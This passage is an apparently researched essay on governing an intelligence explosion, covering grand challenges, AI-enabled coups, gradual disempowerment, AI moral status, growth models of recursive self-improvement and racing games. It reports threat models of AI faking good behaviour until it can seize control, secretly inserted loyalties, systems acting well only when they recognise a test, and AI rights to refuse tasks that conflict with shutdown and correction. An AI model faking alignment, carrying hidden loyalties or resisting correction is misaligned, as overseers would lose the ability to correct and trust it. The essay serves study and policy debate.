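It is also unclear how anyone could check the result. An American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 would find parts of it horrifying, including some that are moral progress, so horror is poor evidence that the AI has made a mistake. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no, but he left open whether the plan needs one. A judge could veto the future out of personal prejudice, but without one, people would commit to a future nobody had examined, which fails the requirement that humans keep the power to correct course. The scheme therefore looks unsafe to build and is more useful as a reminder to leave room for people to discover that they were wrong.

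### The long reflection

People could also do the thinking themselves. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters. It would then take as long as it needed, perhaps centuries, to debate what is worth doing before it did anything irreversible. Nobody would have to model a wiser Fred, because the real Fred and his descendants would have time to become wiser.

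But someone has to make everybody wait, which could be hard once groups are able to settle space. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the minimum energy needed to send out ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99% of the speed of light is less than the Sun puts out in a minute. Nobody who set out later could overtake the probes, and star systems may be easy to defend once someone has settled them. So a single group that grew tired of reflecting could decide the outcome for everyone else. An authority able to prevent that for centuries would have to be extremely powerful. It might also decide which conclusions people may reach, or never let the reflection end. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a world government with no rivals, and with AI to preserve it, could last for an extremely long time.

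They suggest a more modest step, an international agreement that nobody sends probes to settle space beyond the Solar System for now, or without wide approval. An authority would have to control launches to enforce it, but could leave people's opinions and most of their lives alone. Pausing a few irreversible acts is much easier to defend than pausing all major change.

### Which problems can wait for superintelligence

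Even a short list raises the question of what people have to settle beforehand. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can do research to bring about a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To show how this would affect decisions, they imagine the twentieth century happening ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed that even with 24 hours to decide, the government would have taken a far riskier course.

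The paper lists ten "grand challenges", developments that will make the future noticeably better or worse depending on how they are handled. The formal threshold is a thousandth of the difference in value between immediate human extinction and a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and cooperates. Eight appear below, with MacAskill and Moorhouse's reason for starting work on each one early. The other two are abundance, where the danger is that most people miss out on the gains, and unknown unknowns.

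| Grand challenge | Example | Why start early |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Misaligned systems fake good behaviour until they can seize control | It arrives early |
| Highly destructive technologies | Enough insect-sized armed drones to kill everyone on Earth, in one aircraft hangar | It arrives early |
| Concentration of power | A dictator commands a loyal robot army | It arrives early, and chances to prevent it vanish early |
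| Value lock-in | A regime keeps restaffing itself with copies of one loyal AI | Chances vanish early |
| AI agents and digital minds | AI systems can suffer but have no legal protection | Chances vanish early |
| Space governance | One country grabs most of the Solar System's resources | Chances vanish early |
| New competitive pressures | Countries that neglect safety outgrow careful ones | Chances vanish early |
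| Epistemic disruption | Anyone can hire superb AI advocates for any falsehood | It arrives early |

A sceptic could say that only the first row matters. If superintelligence is misaligned, it takes over and nothing else counts, and if it is aligned, it can solve the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait. Their test comes down to three questions:

1. Will the problem arrive before there is AI good enough to deal with it?
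2. Will a chance to deal with it disappear before then?
3. Could work done now bring AI help forward, improve it, or get it to more of the people who need it?

If the answer to all three is no, people can leave the problem to aligned superintelligence.

The search for new medicines can mostly wait, even though the diseases are already here. A chemist who finds a drug candidate by hand today helps only during the years before AI does it far faster, and little is lost for good by waiting. Drug approval is different because better chemistry doesn't speed up its procedures, which take years to change. In 2020, for example, a key meeting on a COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the company had announced its trial results, possibly because American regulators must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. On the second and third questions, then, somebody should be working on drug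 approval now.

The division of space gives nearly the opposite result. Large-scale mining and settlement will come late enough that superintelligence could advise on them, but the rules may be set sooner. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on space by around 2027. The main outer space treaty has lasted almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, so rules agreed around 2027 could still be in force when the first company reaches the asteroids.

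If the United States and China each fear losing a race to superintelligence, both could also gain by agreeing in advance that the winner will share the world's future resources. Most people would value a guaranteed 20% of those resources more than a 20% chance of all of them. If value rises with the square root of the share, for instance, and having everything is worth 1, the guarantee is worth about 0.45 and the gamble 0.2. The two countries would have to agree before either knows who will win, because the winner would be choosing between 100% and 20% and would have no selfish reason to sign. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it would be very hard to make such a promise credible.

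The obvious objection is that these proposals assume alignment is achievable. MacAskill and Moorhouse leave AI takeover to other writers, while noting that there is no widely accepted solution to alignment and that leading experts consider the risk substantial. If alignment fails, a good space treaty is useless. That reduces the value of their preparations but does not remove it. If alignment has a one-half chance of success, work that helps only if it succeeds has half the expected value it would have if success were certain. The objection is stronger against some proposals, such as starting the explosion sooner so that its fastest phase is slower, which would do more harm than good if alignment researchers need those extra years.

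Doubts about alignment also strengthen one of their conclusions. Leaving a problem to aligned superintelligence only makes sense if people can tell that it is aligned. If they can't, it makes sense to leave hardly any problems to it.

### How AI could remove the check on rulers

A seizure of power by people is perhaps the clearest case of a problem that arrives early. The plotters would only need AI of some intermediate ability, and if they succeeded they would control the superintelligence that came later. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that this could happen even in an established democracy. Their reasoning runs as follows:

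1. Rulers today depend on other people. Soldiers hold the weapons, officials carry out the policies and workers produce the wealth. Any of them can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist.
2. AI and robots become able to do these jobs. Armies adopt them for fear of falling behind their rivals, and governments do so for efficiency or to get more obedient staff.
3. Somebody decides whose orders the new staff will follow. A head of state can insist that a commander-in-chief's orders come first, and in a crisis there is little time to argue.
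4. The machines then carry out orders that people might have refused. Strikes and civil disobedience may achieve little, because the state can replace the strikers.
5. After the coup, the ruler can replace even the allies who helped, so nobody is left who could turn against the regime.

The plotters might not need the whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army could not intervene.

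A law requiring military AI to obey the constitution would fail if the AI only pretended to comply. Davidson and colleagues worry that the head of an AI company could secretly have its research AIs make the next generation loyal to him or her. That generation would pass the loyalty on until it reached systems that the army buys. Goal stability would then help the plotter. In 2025 they described existing demonstrations of deceptive AI as basic and easy to detect, but they expect hidden loyalties to become easier to insert once no human engineers have to take part. Detection methods may improve too, though auditors would be at a disadvantage if the company had much better AI than they did.

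Aligning AI does not protect against a coup of this kind, because such a coup works best with AI that does exactly what the plotter wants. A plotter could also seize power using AI they don't realise is misaligned, and then lose that power to the AI.

One can object that human refusal was never very reliable, since many soldiers have fired on crowds. An AI army that always refused to help with a coup would be a better safeguard than a human one. Davidson and colleagues want roughly this kind of safeguard. They recommend that AI obey the law and refuse to assist coups, that outsiders test it for secret loyalties, that armies buy from several suppliers, and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

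Losing human staff is dangerous mainly if nothing replaces the check they provided. Written rules may not fully replace that check, because a ruler can feed an AI false reports about an emergency, and the AI may know less than a soldier about what is happening outside. Barak prefers AI that sticks to its specification and would never act as Petrov did. That preference has a drawback here, because a plotter will look for cases that the specification does not cover.

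### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose nearly all their influence without a coup or any other deliberate attempt to take it, even if methods exist for making each AI system do what its designers intend.

They start from the fact that economies, states and cultures give people at least some of what they want. This happens partly because people deliberately influence these institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions cannot function without people. Firms need workers and customers, and the state needs taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, labour has received around 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output.

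If one firm let AI make its decisions while a competitor still had a manager approve each one, the first firm would be faster and cheaper, and the competitor would have to copy it or close. As this spread, wages would shrink and people would have less to spend, so firms would pay less attention to what people want. The state would come to depend on taxes from AI profits, which would give it less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. If voters tried to slow the process down, firms could spend their growing profits on lobbying and on changing voters' minds. All of this could happen without anyone acting maliciously, and a firm that refused on principle to take part would go out of business.

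Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live better than today while they direct an ever smaller share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI outbids them for land and energy, and they struggle to meet basic needs. Whether relative disempowerment is bad depends partly on ethical values, because someone who cares only about comfort may see nothing wrong with it. That comfort is also precarious, since people without influence can do little if it ends.

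Their closest real example is the oil state, which can ignore its citizens more easily because it does not depend on their taxes. The example is suggestive but limited. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can survive a change in where the state's money comes from. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army, and no state has ever been able to do without people entirely.

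*Why do we need social singularity? (2026)* criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. This objection matters less for an intelligence explosion than for forecasts of disempowerment in the ordinary course of events, because an explosion already involves rapid progress, and that speed gives people less time to notice what they are losing.

A coup and a slow loss of influence also call for different responses. An auditor can look for a plot, but *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many actors and no single defining event. Much of the work of managing it is therefore guiding how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their needs. The two responses can conflict. Sharing powerful AI among many companies and governments makes a coup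 harder, but it also adds competitors, and competition drives the slow loss of influence by pushing people out of decisions.

### If AI systems can be harmed

An intelligence explosion could go well for people and still be a moral disaster if AI systems have moral standing, meaning that their interests count for their own sake. Davidson and colleagues estimate that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain, the largest AI company could run between a million and ten billion copies of human-level AI by 2030.

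Nobody knows what makes a being conscious, so MacAskill and Moorhouse expect society to build vast numbers of AI systems without agreeing on whether they feel anything. Asking the systems may not help, because a company selling AI companions profits if they seem to have feelings, while one selling AI workers avoids trouble if they deny having any. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the possible result with the factory farming of broiler chickens, which have no say in being bred to grow around four times as fast as in the 1950s.

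If AI systems can be harmed, people would owe them at least protection from torture. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that sentient systems should be able to express their interests truthfully, refuse a task for good reasons, and ask to leave their situation. Anyone with a saved copy can restart a system that has left, so to make leaving permanent, the law would have to forbid reloading a copy that had objected. AI systems might also be given the right to own property, make contracts and sue. Voting rights would suit them less well, because one vote per copy would give most of the power to whichever system copied itself fastest.

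These duties conflict with keeping AI correctable. Safety requires that people can shut a system down, change its goals and test it in staged situations where it believes it could resist. Doing the equivalent to a person would be monstrous, but the comparison with AI holds better in some cases than in others:

- Shutdown need not be like death. If the developer saves the system and its memories, it may be closer to a long anaesthetic. Deleting every copy is more serious.
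- Changing a system's goals could be worse than switching it off, because afterwards nobody may be left who wants what the old system wanted. A saved copy of the old version only helps if somebody eventually runs it.
- Deceptive tests may wrong a system that has an interest in the truth, or distress it. Testers can hardly give them up, since a system that recognises a test may behave well for that reason alone.

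Separating the right to refuse work from the right to resist correction removes part of the conflict. A conscientious objector may refuse to fight but may not take over the barracks. An AI could likewise be allowed to refuse a task but still be required to accept shutdown.

Developers could try to remove the rest of the problem by building AI that wants people to correct it, so that correction would not frustrate its wishes. But a developer who can choose an AI's wishes can also make it want to be a servant, and philosophers disagree about whether servitude is still wrong when the servant is willing.

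Giving AI systems rights could make people safer or less safe. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a system with legal ways to pursue its goals has less reason to deceive anyone, but would start from a stronger position if it did try to take over. During an intelligence explosion, there is a good case for putting people's ability to correct AI systems ahead of the systems' rights, because people can restore a system from a saved copy and perhaps compensate it, while humans who have lost control may never get it back. But people have long excused exploitation by promising rights later, so anyone who relies on this argument should set a date for reviewing it and let someone other than the AI's owners do the review.

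### Stewardship conditions

Stewardship here means using power over the intelligence explosion on behalf of everyone it affects, including those who have no say in it. Some of the conditions stewardship adds are fairly uncontroversial, but ethicists can reasonably dispute others.

| Condition before an explosion starts | Do ethicists disagree? |
|---|---|
| Developers publish whom their AI serves and whose orders win in a conflict | Little about publishing; deeply about whom it should serve |
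| No person or small group can direct enough AI to seize a state, and outsiders test for secret loyalties | Little |
| Work has begun on every problem that arrives early or that people will soon lose the chance to solve | Little in principle; more about which problems come first |
| People keep an income and a real say in decisions even when nobody needs their labour | Yes: some value influence for itself, others only for the welfare it protects |
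| Nobody takes irreversible steps, such as settling other stars or fixing an AI's values for good, without wide deliberation | Yes: about how long to wait, and whether the delay costs more than it saves |
| Those who bear the risk have consented | Yes: about whether a majority can consent for everyone, or for future generations |
| Developers keep saved copies of systems that might be conscious, and do not train them to hide signs of distress | Yes: about whether AI can have moral standing at all |
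| Correction and shutdown take priority over the interests of AI systems until an independent review on a fixed date | Yes, strongly: if the systems are conscious, this may permit serious wrongs |

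## Growth models: how fast AI research could accelerate

The faster AI research accelerates once AI does it, the less time people have to check each generation of AI or decide whom it should serve. Good's argument left the rate of acceleration open. In growth models, that rate depends on how AI's growing ability to do research compares with the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement.

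### The model behind most estimates

Most estimates concern an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, with a fixed stock of computer chips. Software here means algorithms, training data and the tools around an AI system. Software efficiency doubles when the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or when another improvement helps research as much as that would.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) starts with a toy example in which one AI writes one research paper a month and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two AIs also need two months, so progress continues at the same pace. If it takes three, they finish in a month and a half and progress speeds up. If it takes six, they need three months and progress slows down.

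The general model replaces papers with a number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. (Cumulative input means all the research anyone has ever done on the problem.) The speed of progress follows from r in four steps:

1. If doubling the research total gives r doublings of efficiency, then one doubling of efficiency requires the total to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
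2. The total grows by that factor every time, so the new research needed for each doubling is also 2^(1/r) times what the last one needed.
3. When AI does the research on fixed hardware, each doubling of efficiency gives twice as many researchers.
4. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

Suppose r is 2 and people have done 100 units of research so far. The first doubling requires 41 more units, bringing the total to 141, and the second requires another 59, bringing it to 200. The second doubling requires about 1.41 times as much work as the first, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes about 0.71 times as long. More generally, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1.

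If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient, go like this:

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 8 days | about 20 months |
| 1 | equally long | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | about 7 years | about 27 years |

The table assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done, but in practice they duplicate each other's work and compete for chips. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, allow for this by multiplying the exponent by a number p, which they estimate at about 0.3. This leaves the threshold at r = 1 but makes progress speed up or slow down less sharply. With p at 0.3, ten doublings take about 39 months at r = 2 and a little under 8 years at r = 0.7.

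### Estimates of r

Nobody can yet measure r for AI that does all the research, but comparing a field's growth with the improvement in its algorithms gives an estimate for human researchers. For image recognition, the research group Epoch got a central estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson also report Epoch's estimates for computer chess (0.8), linear programming (1.1), learning by trial and error (1.6) and programs that solve logic problems (3.5). They get about 4 for algorithms in general, because efficiency improved by 28% a year while the number of programmers grew by about 7%, though they warn that this comparison is especially shaky. Their best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4.

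Davidson and Houlden start from the image-recognition figure and adjust it for the differences between that field and an automated AI company.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| None: training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve AI after its main training | 4 |
| The supply of chips for experiments stops growing | 3 |
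| There are no more easy gains from being first to use larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Ideas get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

The estimate uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around its final figure, which implies about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first. The adjustments affect the result more than the data do. Without the capability adjustment, the same steps would give about 0.6, and progress would slow down. That adjustment is based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, so reasonable people could arrive at figures above or below 1.

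### How big a software-only explosion could be

Davidson and Houlden then simulate what happens after AI takes over the research. They imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which provides 900 times as much labour. Because the supply of chips stays the same, they expect software progress to become only 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. Software then improves until it approaches a ceiling, which they place between 1 million and 10 quadrillion times the starting efficiency.

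One estimate gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

Much of the first result comes from the initial jump in speed, before any feedback. If software progress became eight times faster and stayed at that speed, one year would bring eight years of software progress. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so that counts as four years of overall progress. Fitting ten years of overall progress into one requires either a much bigger jump or feedback that stays strong for a long time.

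The ceiling is the least certain input. To set it, Davidson and Houlden estimate how much less computation a human needs than an AI to learn a profession, then guess how far learning could improve beyond the human brain. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers. Their results also assume that nobody pauses to understand what the AI is doing or to make it safe.

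### Explosive growth without infinity

Taken literally, the simple model with r = 2 predicts infinitely many doublings in less than 21 months. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this prediction depends on treating improvement as continuous. Real AI systems improve in steps, because somebody or something has to design, train and run each new version before it can contribute. He calls the time for one trip around this loop the generation time, and distinguishes kinds of growth that people often lump together:

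- In exponential growth, capability rises by the same percentage in each period.
- In super-exponential growth, the percentage itself rises, for instance from 10% one month to 20% the next and 30% the month after. Capability can still be finite at every date.
- In singular growth, which is an extreme form of super-exponential growth, capability would become infinite by a fixed date.

Singular growth requires infinitely many generations in a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough to keep the total finite. In a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double computer speeds in two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on, and speeds reach infinity after four years. Ord considers this very unlikely because every method of improvement probably has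 some minimum duration. Rewriting the instructions around a model can take seconds, but those gains soon run out unless the model improves too. Better training takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

A minimum time per generation changes the forecast considerably. If r is 2, each generation brings one doubling, and no generation can take less than two months, the first four doublings take as long as before and the other six take two months each. All ten take about 27 months instead of 20, and growth is exponential from the fifth doubling on.

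Ord thinks growth in an intelligence explosion could plausibly accelerate while AI took over the slow human steps, then settle at a very fast exponential rate, and finally flatten out near some ceiling. He doesn't think this pattern would make the explosion safe. Even if AI sped up research tenfold and no further, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### How strong the feedback was in 2026

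The estimates of r above concern a future in which AI does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines the feedback that already exists. Its rough calculation from September 2026 suggests that this feedback is not yet strong enough to produce a self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

In these models, whether AI progress accelerates depends on the product of elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1%. Suppose, for illustration, that making AI 1% better raises research output by 0.5%, and that 1% more research output makes AI 0.8% better. The product is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the original 1% improvement leads to another 0.4%, then 0.16%, and the effect dies out. If the product were above 1, each round would add more than the last.

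This does not contradict Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2, because feedback can be weak while people still do much of the work and become strong once they don't. Cunningham and colleagues also separate narrow capabilities from broad ones, since AI could keep improving at benchmarks for AI research without improving much at other valuable work. An explosion in narrow capabilities might then leave most of the economy unchanged for some time.

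### Compute for experiments

Researchers usually test an idea in AI by training a model with it, which takes a lot of computing power, or compute. The historical estimates of r come from years when the supply of compute grew enormously, so some of the progress credited to researchers may be due to that growth. If a million automated researchers had to share the chips that a thousand people use now, most might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

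Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software also reduces the compute that experiments need. Small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Researchers with plenty of time to think could also remove bugs beforehand and stop failing experiments early. But Eth and Davidson concede that as AI systems grow, informative experiments may have to grow with them, which would cancel out the gains in efficiency.

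The disagreement is mostly about how far thinking can replace experiments. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, more labour always speeds up software progress, and with their median values, 900 times the labour makes it about 15 times faster. If every new idea instead needs some minimum amount of compute, then compute limits the speed of progress, however many researchers there are. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews in which AI researchers guessed that with a tenth of the compute they would make progress 40% more slowly. That suggests compute is less of a limit than it looks, but it is weak evidence about a 900-fold increase in labour, which nobody has experienced.

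Training time is a related problem. When Davidson and Houlden let developers use some of each software improvement to shorten the next training run, their results hardly changed. But in that version they assume training can keep getting shorter, which Ord doubts. In a 2026 report listed in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell likewise argues that limits on doing work in parallel could delay a singularity even after AI has automated the research.

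### Tasks that resist automation

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps someone pick apples. They note that several prominent researchers say AI agents contribute to advanced research but so far pick only the low-hanging fruit. The harder problems that remain could delay research as a whole.

Suppose AI does 95% of the research work instantly and people still have to do the other 5%. If everyone moves to that 5%, those tasks get 20 times as much human effort as before, so research goes at most 20 times faster. The real gain would probably be smaller, because not everyone is good at those tasks and some of them have to be done one after another. If people had to keep doing 20% of the work, research would go at most five times faster.

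A 20-fold speed-up would be dramatic, but it would not be an intelligence explosion. Making AI better at the tasks it already does would not speed up research any further, because the people doing the remaining tasks would still limit the pace. For progress to keep accelerating, AI has to keep taking over those tasks until almost none are left. They might include choosing which questions to pursue, or judging results that no automatic test can score.

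### The time physical experiments take

Some experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates research under this constraint. An artificial researcher looks for useful discoveries among many more dead ends, and some discoveries are possible only after others. Its intelligence is defined as the probability that it picks the best available idea instead of a random one. Each test takes a fixed time, 100 times longer in the physical setting than in the digital one.

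A researcher that always picked the best idea needed 902 units of time in the physical setting and 9.4 in the digital one, though the problems also differed somewhat in difficulty. Luuk also derives a limit on how much intelligence can help. If one researcher picks the best idea 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the better one can be at most nine times as fast, however many dead ends there are.

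The smarter researcher's lead in the digital setting also fell, from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, when ten of the steps needed slow, compulsory approval. It wasted little time on dead ends, so waiting for approval took up a larger share of its total time.

Luuk concludes that governments and companies should focus less on limiting AI's intelligence and more on what it is allowed to do and know. They could require several people to approve dangerous actions, for instance, or protect critical systems with physical keys.

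Luuk assumes that intelligence doesn't shorten experiments, so the simulation can't show that this is true. A clever researcher might run a thousand tests at once or design one experiment that settles many questions. Luuk acknowledges that the model omits learning by reasoning alone and building new ideas from earlier results.

He also makes an exception for purely digital work, where tests can be fast, and most AI research is digital. Slow experiments are therefore a strong reason to expect delays in new medicines, chips and weapons, but a much weaker reason to expect a delay in the software explosion. A company could still slow that explosion by refusing to give a new system any chips until people had approved it.

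### The sceptical case and its date

El Louadi argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025) that sixty years after Good's paper, nobody had observed an intelligence explosion or even its beginnings. He wrote that self-improvement experiments had produced modest gains that levelled off after a cycle or two, and that humans had made every major advance in AI design. He added that annual R&D spending had grown from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

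The exam scores are poor evidence because they can't exceed 100%, so gains must shrink as AI approaches that limit. El Louadi also assumes that during an explosion each improvement would take less effort than the one before. But *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can accelerate in calendar time even when each improvement takes more work than the last. With r = 2, for instance, each doubling needs 41% more research than the previous one but still arrives sooner.

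His main claim has held up better, though it predates the 2026 measurements inside companies such as Anthropic. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) makes the milder claim that greater AI participation in research does not by itself demonstrate sustained self-improvement. Together with the finding by Cunningham and colleagues, this suggests that nobody had shown a runaway process by autumn 2026. That is only weak evidence that one won't start later, because the feedback may stay weak until AI can do nearly all the work.

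### What growth models cannot establish

These models can show which assumptions lead to an explosion, but not that one will happen. Near the threshold, small errors in r greatly change the predicted timing. In the simple model with a first doubling of six months, ten doublings take about 46 months at r = 1.1 and 87 months at r = 0.9, and the published uncertainty in r is far larger than the gap between those two values.

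Better measurements would help, but Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can confirm an explosion or rule one out without strong assumptions about how returns change later. Accelerating progress may later hit a limit, and slow progress may speed up once a bottleneck disappears.

It also isn't clear which measure of progress a growth model should use. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, which means their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Software efficiency is easier to define than intelligence, but a model of efficiency mainly predicts how much AI labour there will be. If a competent researcher lacks some ability, a million copies of that researcher may lack it too.

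The models also have no term for alignment. In them, more AI means more research, whatever the systems' goals are, so we could not tell from even a perfect estimate of r whether the result would be safe.

### Why oversight has to keep pace

People can only correct a system if they find its flaws before it has built its successors. Suppose r is 2, the first doubling takes six months, and every doubling is a new generation that needs two months of testing. At first, the tests on each generation finish before the next one is built, but the fifth generation takes only a month and a half to build. If nobody waits for the tests, the results for the sixth generation arrive after the tenth is finished, and by then a serious flaw in the sixth could have spread through four more.

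A test can take longer than a generation of AI even when progress is slowing down. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes one month. The next three take 41, 55 and 74 days, so a two-month test is too slow for the first three generations. Software still becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. For oversight, the time between generations therefore matters more than whether r is above 1.

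A rule that every successor must pass its tests before it builds anything therefore also limits the pace, because the time between generations must be at least as long as people need to test a system, understand the results and fix any problems they find. In the example with r = 2, waiting two months after each generation would double the time for ten generations from about 20 months to 40. This minimum time between generations would also rule out singular growth, even if the technology allowed it. Developers could adopt the rule themselves, or a legal speed limit could impose it.

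Developers would want to speed up the tests instead. AI can help, provided the AI doing the checking doesn't share the flaws of the system it checks. But some tests can't go faster, since finding out how a system behaves over six months of use takes six months. Tests may also take longer as systems become capable of longer and more complicated tasks, and then new generations would have to come more slowly.

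A company that updates its AI continuously may have no clear generations, but it could meet the same condition by limiting how much the system improves before the next full round of tests. If AI advanced ten times as fast as it does today, it would make 20 months of progress at today's pace during a two-month test, so the limit would have to be tight.

Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times. If they also reported how long their safety tests take, outsiders could see whether oversight was falling behind while there was still time to slow down.

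## Game theory and economics: when to proceed, slow down or stop

A developer that waits two months for safety tests gives its rivals two months to overtake it. Whether waiting makes sense depends on what the rivals will do, and game theory is the study of such choices. A developer without rivals would still have to decide how much risk to accept for the benefits of superintelligence, and how long to delay those benefits to reduce the risk. Economists and philosophers have modeled those choices too. The inputs are mostly guesses, so the models are more useful for finding out which guesses matter than for deciding what to do.

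### Starting when someone else might

At the event where Conitzer's group listed its conditions, some people described recursive self-improvement as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither had. Others, including Geoffrey Irving, disagreed. Conitzer wrote down a small game to find out when the description fits.

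Two players each decide whether to start. Starting brings a player a benefit of 1 and does expected damage d to both players, including the one who starts. (Conitzer writes r for the damage, but it has nothing to do with the r of the growth models.) If damages add up, two starts do twice as much damage as one, and a player gets:

| | d = 1/4 | d = 3/4 | d = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both start | 1/2 | −1/2 | −2 |
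| Only this player starts | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| Only the other player starts | −1/4 | −3/4 | −3/2 |
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When d is 1/4, both players start and both are better off. When d is 3/4, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gains 1/4 by starting, whatever the other does, but both end up at −1/2 instead of the 0 they would have had if neither had started. When d is 3/2, starting hurts even the player who starts, so a completely selfish player would hold back.

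The range in which the dilemma holds follows in three steps:

1. Starting gives a player 1 and costs it d, whatever the other does, so it pays when d is below 1.
2. If both start, each gets 1 − 2d, which is worse than 0 when d is above 1/2.
3. So the players face a dilemma only when d is between 1/2 and 1.

With more developers, the dilemma covers a wider range of d. If ten developers all start, each gets 1 − 10d, so the dilemma begins at d = 1/10. A level of danger at which two companies would both gain by starting can therefore leave ten companies worse off than if none had started.

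Most people at the event would have put d well above 3/2. If they are right and damages add up, an accurate idea of the risk is enough to keep developers from starting, without a treaty. But the game assumes both players agree on d. A developer that believes d is 1/4 will start no matter how worried its rival is.

### When a second start adds no danger

The damage from two attempts may not be double the damage from one. Perhaps recursive self-improvement always ends humanity or never does, in which case two attempts are no more dangerous than one. If both players start, each then gets 1 − d instead of 1 − 2d, and the other payoffs stay the same.

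When d is below 1, both players start and both gain, so there is no dilemma. When d is above 1, the game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither player can do better by changing its own choice alone. When d is 3/2, for example, a player whose opponent holds back gets 0 by holding back too and −1/2 by starting. If the opponent starts, the player gets −3/2 by holding back and −1/2 by starting. So it is stable for both to hold back as long as each expects the other to, but it is also stable for both to start. Conitzer thinks this is closer to the argument people sometimes make for going ahead, that the other side will do it anyway.

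Conitzer illustrates this with two people who rent the two halves of a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and if the house is flammable, one lit candle will burn all of it down. Someone living there alone would never take the risk, but a tenant whose neighbour lights candles every evening is no safer for going without. The best reason he can think of for both tenants to end up lighting candles is habit. They used to light tiny, harmless ones, and carried on when the shops had only big ones. AI companies may likewise be so used to pushing ahead with weaker systems that they all expect each other to push ahead with this too. He thinks people should be able to coordinate on the safer choice.

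A player who thinks the other will start with probability q has an expected payoff of −dq from holding back and 1 − d from starting. Holding back is therefore better if q is below 1 − 1/d. This threshold is one third when d is 3/2 and nine tenths when d is 10, so restraint requires less trust when the danger is greater. Extra players make restraint much harder. With nine rivals and d at 3/2, the chance that any of them starts has to stay below one third. If they decide independently, each has to be more than 95% likely to hold back.

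Conitzer expects the truth to lie between his two extremes. If a second start adds half as much damage as the first, there is a dilemma when d is between 2/3 and 1 and there are two equilibria when d is between 1 and 2. When d is above 2, no one has a reason to start.

Conitzer's game assumes that a player gets no benefit from someone else's start, but a country that expects to be at the mercy of the winner would count another player's start as a loss. Suppose that loss is 1 and falls only on a player who held back. Then d = 3/2 gives two equilibria even when damages add up, and a frightened player may start something that it knows will hurt it.

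The game also assumes that both players choose once, without seeing each other's choice. An actual intelligence explosion would take months, and a rival might notice. Suppose damages add up and d is 3/4. A player who sees the other start would start too, since −1/2 is better than −3/4. A player who expects this response would do better to wait, because starting would lead to −1/2 instead of the 1/4 from starting alone. This deterrent works only if each side can see what the other is doing in time to respond, so it depends on how well they can verify an agreement.

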